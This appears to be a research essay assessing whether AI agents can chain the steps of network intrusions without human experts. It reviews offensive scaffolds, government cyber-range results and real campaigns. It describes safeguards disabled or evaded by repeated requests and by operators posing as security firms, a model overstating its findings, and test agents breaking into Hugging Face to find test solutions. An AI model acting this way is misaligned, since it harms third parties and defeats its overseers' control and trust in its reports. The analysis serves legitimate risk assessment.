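Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, basing some on real attacks such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, and generated the other 30 with a program. The best competing system gave the model an ordinary command line and instructions written with an expert's help. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts of up to 75 minutes each at every network.

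| Result | Incalmo | Best competing system |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one key target in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Reached at least one key target in every attempt | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Reached every key target over the five attempts | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each. Incalmo also made more difference than model size. On ten of the networks, small models with Incalmo reached a target in nine, while larger models with the ordinary command line did so in two.

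These networks had no defenders, and their flaws were all publicly known. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of Incalmo's tools with the test scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. So Incalmo's lead is partly due to how well its tools matched the test.

### Was planning the weak part?

Incalmo lets the model choose the next action, then carries it out and keeps the records. If a model that failed alone succeeds with Incalmo, it may have been able to plan all along, which would contradict the argument that it needs an expert to steer it.

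In a simulated Equifax network, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with ordinary tools searched its own computer, decided the environment was too restricted, and gave up before looking for the target. With Incalmo, it copied data from all 48 databases. Anthropic inferred that the model could already reason strategically when software handled the technical actions.

But Incalmo also makes planning easier. Singer and colleagues examined two networks where the competing system had done best, and found that 47% to 90% of its commands, depending on the model and network, had nothing to do with the attack. Incalmo offers a model only five actions, which removes most opportunities to do something irrelevant. The route service can also suggest what to do next.

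Singer and colleagues also removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Networks where it reached a target |
|---|---|
| Complete Incalmo, with ten different models | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| The planner has 19 smaller ready-made actions instead of the five large ones | 0 of 10 with every model |
| The planner can't consult the records or the route service | 1 to 5 fewer than complete Incalmo |
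| Sonnet 3.5 replaces all the components that carry out actions | 0 of 3 |

No attack succeeded with the 19 smaller actions, even though they included ready-made exploits and the models could still consult the records and routes. This suggests that the models had trouble combining small actions into a complete step, which is chaining on a smaller scale. So whether a model "can do the steps but not join them" depends partly on how large the steps are.

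Removing the planner's access to the records and routes hurt performance less, so the model could often choose the next large action without advice. But the components still consulted both services, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform without those services at all.

Attacks succeeded on all three networks tested when Sonnet 3.5 replaced only the component that moves to another machine, but failed on all three when it replaced every component. Compounding errors could explain the failures, though the model's limit of ten interactions per action may also have contributed.

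Incalmo's remaining failures look more like planning mistakes of two kinds, either of which an expert could correct in a sentence. In the three networks where it never reached a target, the model had to scan from outside and then again from inside, but its planning didn't seem to account for the second scan revealing something new. In other networks, it reached one target and stopped without querying the route service for more.

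### A formula for when to change course

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) is by Deng, Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original PentestGPT. They put more of the blame on planning. In 58% of the 200 failed runs they examined, the agent had adequate tools and knowledge but managed the attack badly. They argue that agents lack experienced testers' ability to sense whether a line of attack is worth pursuing.

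Their new scaffold, PentestGPT v2, replaces this intuition with a difficulty score for each line of attack:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 by comparison with the other lines of attack. E measures how strong the evidence is, C is the share of the model's working memory in use, and S is the success rate on this line so far. The agent gathers more information when the score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. In between, the model decides which to do. The agent drops a line whose score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but can return to it if it finds a new password.

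Suppose an agent in the bookshop has only a vague suspicion about the file server, with H = 0.8, E = 0.3, C = 0.5 and S = 0.2. The score is 0.71, so it keeps looking. It then finds a password and confirms that it works. If H falls to 0.2, E rises to 1 and S rises to 0.5, the score drops to 0.26 and the agent attacks.

On a practice network of five Windows machines, PentestGPT v2 took control of four, while earlier scaffolds running the same models took control of two at most. Deng and colleagues attribute its gains on multi-step attacks mainly to planning and memory. Better tools mattered more on short web tasks, where they raised the success rate from 54% to 68%.

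This is consistent with the argument that planning is a weakness, but it undermines the claim that an expert has to be present to correct that weakness, because a fairly crude formula did part of the job. One of the testers in Yu and colleagues' trial used experience to notice that an attack was taking too long, which is roughly what the formula is meant to detect.

### ARTEMIS on a live network

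In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a university's working network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals, each paid $2,000, searched the network for weaknesses for up to ten hours. Several agents did the same, including two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built.

In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and assigns work to other agents, with up to eight running at once in Lin and colleagues' test. Another module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the software summarises the work, clears the model's memory and restarts it. Tester A12 did something similar in Yu and colleagues' trial by refusing to accept an agent's report of a dead end. Other scaffolds in Lin and colleagues' test stopped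 early, one within 20 minutes.

Participants earned points for the severity and technical difficulty of what they found:

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Place among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

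The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5's score ranged from 19.4 to 53.2 depending on the scaffold, although each combination of model and scaffold ran only once. On Cybench's self-contained puzzles, ARTEMIS did hardly better than CyAgent with the same model (48.6% against 45.9%). We would expect such a small gap if the scaffold mainly helps an agent organise a long job.

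ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals, who had 69 of their 71 submissions accepted. In one case it reported a successful login because the server had returned a normal response, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

The ranking also doesn't show that ARTEMIS can join the steps of an attack. Participants scored points for separate weaknesses, and no final target required them to combine several. The best professionals were more likely to use a weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one system, eight of the ten professionals found a flaw that gave control of a Windows machine, but ARTEMIS missed it and reported a minor fault.

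### What hints added

Lin and colleagues then chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They had the GPT-5 version look for each one with five levels of help, ranging from a detailed hint to only the machine's name. It had one attempt of up to two hours at each level.

ARTEMIS found every weakness at least once. It succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts with the three stronger levels of hint and in 1 of 8 with the two weaker levels, though the paper's text and table disagree about one of the weaknesses. Lin and colleagues concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them.

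This is some of the best evidence in their study for a hidden capability that a person can bring out. But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers, and even the detailed hints didn't always work. The hints helped ARTEMIS find individual weaknesses, but nobody tested whether they would also help it build one step on another.

### Supervisors and critics

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software advises agents during the attack. The study placed 40 vulnerable web services in one environment without telling the agents what the services were or where their flaws lay. Several agents take turns working on each service. A supervisor summarises what one agent learned and writes a task for the next. If three agents fail, a critic starts reviewing the current agent's work and can tell it to change direction.

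The six models Rani and colleagues tested recovered between 5 and 11 of the 40 hidden strings. In two further challenges, which contained five strings in total, agents had to break into a public-facing service and use it to reach a hidden one. No model recovered more than two of those five strings, so supervision by software didn't reliably get agents from a foothold to the next machine.

The critic helped in at least one case. After five agents had failed to get past a filter, the critic suggested several methods they had not tried. The supervisor included these suggestions in its handover to a sixth agent, which used one and succeeded. The critic then wrongly judged that this agent had made up its result.

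Rani and colleagues did not test the system without its supervisor or critic, so we don't know how much either contributed. They did vary the budget and the number of agents. Solved services needed fewer than two agents on average, so the critic, which appears only after three failures, can't have played a part in most successes. Unsolved services, which were probably harder, used about four to nine agents, but using more agents rarely led to success. The solve rates in this experiment are much higher than in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain why, so they are a poor guide to how well the system works.

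Two other systems provide the missing comparison, although neither is a close match. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a penetration-testing agent with one module that corrects faulty attack commands and another that prevents redundant actions. It succeeded in 84% of 70 runs with both modules, 71% without command correction, 66% without redundancy prevention, and 54% without either. In *COHORT* (2026), agents defend a simulated network by proposing changes to stop an attack. A single agent's changes worked 10.7% of the time, and those from a team of specialised agents that criticised and revised its proposals worked 46.7% of the time. About three-quarters of the gain came from the specialised roles and a quarter from the criticism.

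Software can therefore correct some mistakes that an expert might otherwise catch. None of these experiments added a human expert to the same system, so they don't show how much an expert could still contribute.

### Paying for expertise once

An obvious objection is that the software still relies on experts, because their knowledge is built into it. Singer and colleagues modelled Incalmo on how professional attackers work. Lin and colleagues designed the second version of ARTEMIS after comparing the agent's approach with that of one of the professionals. PentestGPT v2 includes reusable procedures that encode experts' attack patterns, with alternatives to try when a tool fails.

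The reply is right that the knowledge came from the scaffold's designers, so a high autonomous score with such a scaffold doesn't mean that the model needed no expertise. But it matters who needs to have that expertise, because if an expert must guide every attack, the number of skilled people limits the number of attacks. The code for Incalmo, ARTEMIS and PentestGPT v2 is public, so a user can benefit from their designers' knowledge without having it.

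A scaffold can also cost less than an expert. If both methods work equally well and use the same amount of AI, building a scaffold is cheaper than hiring an expert to guide each attack once the number of attacks exceeds F/(hw), where F is the cost of building the scaffold, h is the hours of guidance per attack, and w is the expert's hourly pay. For example, if the scaffold takes 500 hours of expert work and guidance takes eight hours per attack, then at $60 an hour the scaffold costs $30,000 and guidance costs $480 per attack. Building the scaffold is then cheaper from the 63rd attack onward. Someone who downloads the scaffold for free saves money from the first attack.

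The software can also be expensive to run. Lin and colleagues advertise ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but that version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

The scaffold also saves less time if an expert has to adapt it to every new network. If adapting it takes six of the eight hours in the example, the scaffold breaks even only after 250 attacks. Incalmo's results show that this is a real problem. It did very well on its own test networks, but on the university network it stalled early and found nothing, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid structure.

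A capable model can sometimes make up for an unreliable tool. In a simulated attack described by Anthropic, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature. When the tool failed, the model detected the failure and used a different known method. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory estimated that the system reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks.

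Built-in expertise can also become unnecessary as models improve. Deng and colleagues compared five older scaffolds on 104 web tasks. The scaffolds scored 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so even the worst scaffold with the newer model beat the best with the older one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the simulated Equifax attack without Incalmo in two of five attempts, using tools that Anthropic described as standard and open-source, as quoted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026). AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that a larger token budget also helped on its cyber ranges. But without the specialised toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine ranges that Anthropic tested.

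## Do the newest models still need someone to join the steps?

Incalmo and ARTEMIS made up for weaknesses in models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may no longer have those weaknesses. AISI is well placed to find out because it has tested successive models, working without human help, on the same cyber ranges.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, starting with the intruder already inside the network and ending with control of all of it. AISI planted the weaknesses, so a complete route exists. Nobody defends the network.

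| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Finished attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

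The results up to February 2026 fit the argument for expert steering well. AISI compared seven models released over 18 months. Each generation got further than the last on the same budget, but none finished. The best single run completed 22 steps.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. With more tokens, an agent can search again for a password it has lost, or abandon a failed approach and try a different one. A bigger budget therefore partly replaces a person who would remind the agent of the password or point out that its approach was wrong.

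Each further step costs more, however, because every tenfold increase in tokens adds only about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps per tenfold increase and still had 16 to go. If the trend continued that far, which nobody has tested, finishing would take several hundred times as many tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with this model at about $85, so a complete attack would cost tens of thousands of dollars. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, or $1,200 at $60 an hour, so for Opus 4.6 an expert looked much cheaper than more tokens.

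It is less clear that the expert would have helped by joining the steps. In its paper on the seven models, AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, including about six for the 22 steps completed in the best run. On average, that is about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. Agents may have stalled because the later steps were harder, not because there were too many to keep track of.

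AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to join all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across the ten attempts, all with the same budget, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, a little past halfway.

A model in this position has a lot to gain from occasional correction. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 30% of attempts would mean it succeeded at each step about 96% of the time. A helper who fixed four out of five failures would then raise the share of finished attacks from 30% to 79%. For the later version of Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on in May, the same calculation gives an increase from 60% to 90%. The possible gain shrank from 49 percentage points to 30 without the release of a new model. Each version made only ten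 attempts, so the difference between three and six successes could be chance, but the later version also finished a range that the earlier one had failed to finish.

That range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In AISI's paper, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure doesn't show that it lacked specialist knowledge of industrial equipment, which an engineer could supply. The later version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

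GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones in two of ten attempts according to the news site gentic.news, and in three according to AISI's later post. Either way, models from two companies could join 32 steps by spring 2026, though not reliably.

Both ranges made it easier to join the steps than in a real intrusion, because the designers had arranged for each step to make the next one possible. An agent that found a password could be fairly sure it was useful for something, which someone attacking a real company could not assume.

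### A network with no planted route

AISI removed this advantage in its next range, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report on the tests, describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit an attack path that nobody put there intentionally.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows networks, for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have their own dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software protects the machines. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agents started without login details and were told only to gain administrator control of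 the research systems.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

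AISI says that both Astra models got in by carrying out original security research. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges. Using a discovery about one system to attack another is a clear case of chaining. The agents also had to work out what the steps on Zero Energy could be, rather than rediscover steps that a designer had laid out, as on The Last Ones.

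A larger token budget does not explain the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, whereas Opus 4.6 got halfway through an easier range with 100 million.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves an expert little room to raise its completion rate. It might still fail sometimes, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in 20. An expert's help would therefore probably add less than 22 percentage points on this range, if it added anything.

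A human guide could still save time. If a guide could make every run as fast as the fastest one, the median time would fall by about two-thirds. Zorz notes that AISI lists human steering, better scaffolding and bigger budgets among the things that could improve its results. AISI did not test steering or measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that OpenAI released in July 2026, could not solve the range alone, so it would have been a better subject for a test of steering. An expert guiding it through the range would have been strong evidence for the argument. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. More time and tokens require money but no expertise.

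### What Zero Energy leaves open

AISI describes several limits of the test, which affect the finding about chaining in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, so these limits did not make the range easy enough for every recent model to solve.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A member of the public therefore could not expect to repeat AISI's result. The refusals don't weaken the finding that the model can join the steps, because a model can refuse a task it is able to plan. For the same reason, a low score with safeguards on would be poor evidence that a model is bad at joining the steps. A person might raise that score by getting the model to cooperate, which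 is a different skill from planning an intrusion. OpenAI offers a more permissive version to security professionals it has approved, so they don't face the same refusals.

The lack of active defenders is a more serious limit. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems investigated or responded to alerts. In a real company, a security team that noticed the intruder could change passwords and disconnect machines. The agent would then have to realise that some of its information was out of date and make a new plan. Zero Energy shows that the Astra models can join steps while the network stays the same, but not that they could do so against defenders who respond.

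*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) suggests that a defender could make a large difference. Without one, AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on several kinds of range. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker took none of its 15 machines in 48 minutes. On a company network, the same defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. These experiments predate the Astra models, which might do better against a defender. But even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy lasted more than five hours, which would give a defender a long time to react.

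An experienced intruder might help an agent avoid attention by telling it which actions get noticed, and Zero Energy could not have shown a need for that help. But a human guide slows an attack if the agent has to wait for replies. We can't tell which effect is larger without a comparison of guided and unguided agents on a defended network.

The simulated network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Thesis9 points out that a small network gives agents less to search but also fewer ways in. The results from RangeBench's larger networks suggest that clutter makes agents perform worse but doesn't stop them. The network's small size matters more for the claim that agents can keep track of what they have found than for the claim that they can invent a route, since a larger network would probably contain more routes.

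A setup error weakens the finding more directly. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services from their starting machine, without first taking over the machines exposed to the outside. AISI says the agents effectively started with an attacker's foothold, though without login details. They skipped the move from the exposed part of the network to the protected part, where the unaided agent in Yu and colleagues' trial got stuck. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence about joining steps inside a network, but not about getting inside one.

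Real companies also misconfigure their routers, and the agents had to discover this unplanned opening themselves. But we can't tell from this result whether they would have found another way in if the router had worked properly. The next version of the range should settle this, because it will have two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

Other limits concern individual steps. AISI turned off some Windows features that protect stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both may have made it easier to break into particular machines. The agents also had a narrow goal and always knew what to look for, while a thief who wants a company's most valuable research has to decide which files those are. The agents had no internet access, which made the test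 harder than a real attack in that respect.

### Joining the steps or doing the hard ones?

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on single tasks, multi-stage attacks and real products, and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison can help show which of these abilities improved.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
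| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real products, rated easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, rated medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, rated hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, rated elite | 0% | 0% |

The multi-stage scenarios come from CyScenarioBench, a private benchmark from Irregular. Irregular studied real incidents and drew attack trees, which show the routes open to an attacker and what each step requires. It then built new networks to match. *CyScenarioBench* describes simulated employees, whom an agent may have to deceive, and monitoring tools that respond to the agent's actions. The scenarios test whether an agent chooses a workable route, stays within the constraints and recovers when it has misunderstood the network.

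Irregular designed the benchmark because models often did well on single tasks but failed when they had to put them in order or deal with their own errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores seem to fit this pattern. It did very well on two of the three kinds of single task but succeeded in only about a quarter of its attempts at the scenarios.

Errors on individual steps could explain those figures without any poor chaining. An agent that completes each step 85% of the time would finish 27% of eight-step attacks, if its errors were independent. GPT-6 Astra's failures are harder to explain this way, because it succeeded at all the single tasks outside evasion but still failed 41% of the time on the scenarios. It may have joined the steps badly, or the scenarios may have required skills that the single tasks don't cover. Evasion is also a plausible cause, since an agent that gets past defences half the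 time would fail about half of the attacks in which it has to do so once.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios. Its average success rate was 59% overall, or about two-thirds in those nine. It therefore had all the skills it needed for almost every scenario, including the ability to join the steps, but didn't use them well on every attempt. An expert watching the runs might have rescued many of the failures, but a second or third attempt without an expert might have done the same.

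The results on real products show a different kind of limit. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 challenges based on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody planted flaws in these products, and an agent often has to find one that the maker doesn't know about. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. For example, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a widely used database system and worked out how to use it to take control of the server program. But it solved none of the elite challenges and left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved.

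Irregular's difficulty ratings are predictions, and they don't fit the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three levels below elite, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, though, and that result is still informative.

Tests of exploit writing show a similar gap. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but only 39% when the test used vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the older vulnerabilities may have been in its training data, so the lower score is a better guide to how it would do against a target whose flaws nobody has written about.

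For GPT-6 Astra, the hard part seems to have moved at least partly from joining steps to carrying out particular ones. It can connect ordinary steps over many hours, as it did on Zero Energy, but it often can't find or exploit a flaw in a well-made product. In 2023, people described the opposite problem, in which models knew the individual techniques but could not connect them.

OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" hacking capability separates the two abilities. A model qualifies if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating. The Zero Energy runs are evidence for the ability to carry out whole attacks, but GPT-6 Astra failed every elite challenge,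 which does not support the claim about exploits.

Irregular and AISI reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about GPT-6 Astra, probably because they mean different things by "hardened". Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI reported that it solved a hardened network every time. AISI followed good practice in designing its network but ran it without the latest updates and with some protections off, whereas Irregular used current products. Even a well-designed network can be compromised if an attacker finds a mistake in how its parts fit together, and exploiting such a mistake depends more on joining steps than on breaking individual defences.

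A hard step is also difficult to distinguish from a chain of small ones. Finding a new flaw in a database system may take many hours of planning and testing, so an agent that fails an elite challenge may be planning badly within what a tester counts as one step. The tests of Incalmo with smaller actions had the same problem.

If the hard part is now finding a working exploit, human experts can help most by supplying one. Telling the agent which machine to attack next adds little if it already chooses well, but a missing exploit could let it succeed where it would otherwise fail. In the bookshop, the agent might identify that it needs administrator rights on the file server and plan how to use them, but find no flaw that would give it those rights. A person who knew of a secret flaw could provide it, and the agent would do the rest. The human would then be supplying a step for the model to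 join to the others, whereas the argument for steering assumes the reverse.

Such help may also come from people who don't know how to run an intrusion. Exploits for unknown flaws are rare, but anyone who has one could give it to an agent. Access to an exploit would then matter more than experience in planning attacks. None of these tests gave an agent a missing exploit to see how much further it got, so the size of the gain is unknown. There might be no gain on the elite challenges if human experts can't solve them either.

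### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models may still need experts to steer them, because they trail the best closed models. In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI judged the gap to be four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

| | Closed model with similar results on single tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
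|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Both open-weight models did worse on the whole attack than their results on single tasks would suggest. This is clearer for GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on single tasks at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16. GLM-5.2 may well have fallen behind because it is worse at joining the steps.

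AISI does not draw that conclusion. It says that the record of a stalled run can't show whether the agent lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and carry out a long attack. It also treats the comparison on cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the one on single tasks, because it has many tasks but few ranges. The overall match on single tasks could hide a difference in the one skill that the next step required.

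An expert could help separate these explanations, though AISI did not try this. If a hint about where to go next got GLM-5.2 moving again, the trouble would probably be planning. If it needed someone to carry out the next step but then continued without help, it would have lacked the skill for that step. If it stalled again a few steps after either kind of help, the help would not have revealed a large hidden capability.

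These models are especially cheap to run repeatedly. AISI estimates that a run with 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. Repeated runs could replace an expert, unless the agent fails each time because it lacks the same skill.

RangeBench reports better results for a newer open-weight model, Kimi-K3, but the model's success depended heavily on what it knew about the targets at the start. An expert who can find that information during an attack might therefore still help Kimi-K3 a lot, even though the model connects steps well when it has the information. AISI planned to test the same model once its weights were public.

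Open-weight models matter for risk because their developers can't enforce safeguards after release. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the models refused few requests, and repeating a request was enough to get past a refusal. Attackers are already using such models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It adds that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new. An agent can exploit such weaknesses without being able to solve an elite challenge, but it still has to get from one ordinary step to the next.

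If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models should match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because the models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro caught up with came before the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Open-weight developers may take longer to reproduce that jump, and until they do, people using their models would still benefit from an expert's help.

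## Who joined the steps in real intrusions and professional work?

AISI's ranges have no security staff responding to the attack and no client to satisfy. Real intrusions and professional security work involve both, and a few public cases are detailed enough to show which decisions people kept for themselves.

Two of these cases are attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its models for espionage, and in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The other two are authorised work. James Kettle, a web-security researcher, built a system to invent new attacks, and AISI had models attack its own cloud platform.

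| Case | Who chose the target | Who ordered the steps | Who checked the results | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | People | The model and the software around it, with human approval at key points | People | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
| Hugging Face | The agents | The agents | The agents | Records from both companies |
| Kettle's research | Kettle chose the field and a pool of websites that permit testing | Software, until Kettle followed up a discovery | Mostly ordinary code, then Kettle | Kettle's own account |
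| AISI's cloud test | People | An agent in one test, a person with a model in another | Engineers | AISI's own account |

### Espionage with human approvals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group of spies, GTG-1002, who used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

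An operator entered a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and prepared an exploit, and a person approved its use. Claude then broke in and collected passwords and other credentials, and a person authorised using them to reach more machines. Finally, Claude sorted the data it found, and a person decided what to take.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked on a database for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. In both, the operator's share of the total time was at most about a seventh.

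Between approvals, Claude joined many of the steps itself. It worked out which credentials opened which services, as the tester in the bookshop does with the saved password. But the operators' software helped by tracking the state of the attack and managing the moves from one phase to the next, much as Incalmo does.

People may still have mattered a lot despite their small share of the work, because an approval takes a few minutes whether it is a formality or prevents a serious mistake. Anthropic does not say how often operators refused a proposal or changed the plan. However, they stepped in when the operation became riskier, such as before using stolen passwords, and an agent would not obviously get stuck at those points. A spy agency might want a person to approve such decisions however good its agent was.

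The operators were more clearly needed to check results, because Claude often overstated its findings. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A program can test whether a password works, but judging whether a document is worth stealing is harder to automate.

The operators also had to get Claude to cooperate, so they pretended to work for security firms and gave it small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Part of the purpose was to hide the plan from the model, but someone studying the campaign could mistake this for planning help that the model needed.

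Irregular read the campaign as consistent with models that are tactically useful but lack the strategic coherence to run a whole campaign. The campaign is equally consistent with a more capable model under close supervision, and nobody ran it without the human approvals to see which explanation is right. Anthropic inferred the division of labour partly from the speed and volume of requests, and could see only what the group did with Claude.

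Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. People still set the targets and reviewed what to steal. But among suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, operators very often did not understand the networks they were attacking and left the specifics to the AI. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

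An operator who doesn't understand a network can hardly work out how to move through it, so in these cases, at least, an expert was not joining the steps as the attack went along. A Russian espionage group used human expertise in its phishing operations mainly to refine the reusable instructions that guided the agents, rather than to steer each attack.

None of these hacking cases involved Mythos-class models. Anthropic chose them as the most notable ones it had found, so they don't show how a typical criminal works.

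### An attack nobody ordered

The Hugging Face intrusion had no human operator. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model, with their refusals reduced. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder got into a machine that processes datasets, gained more control of it, collected credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

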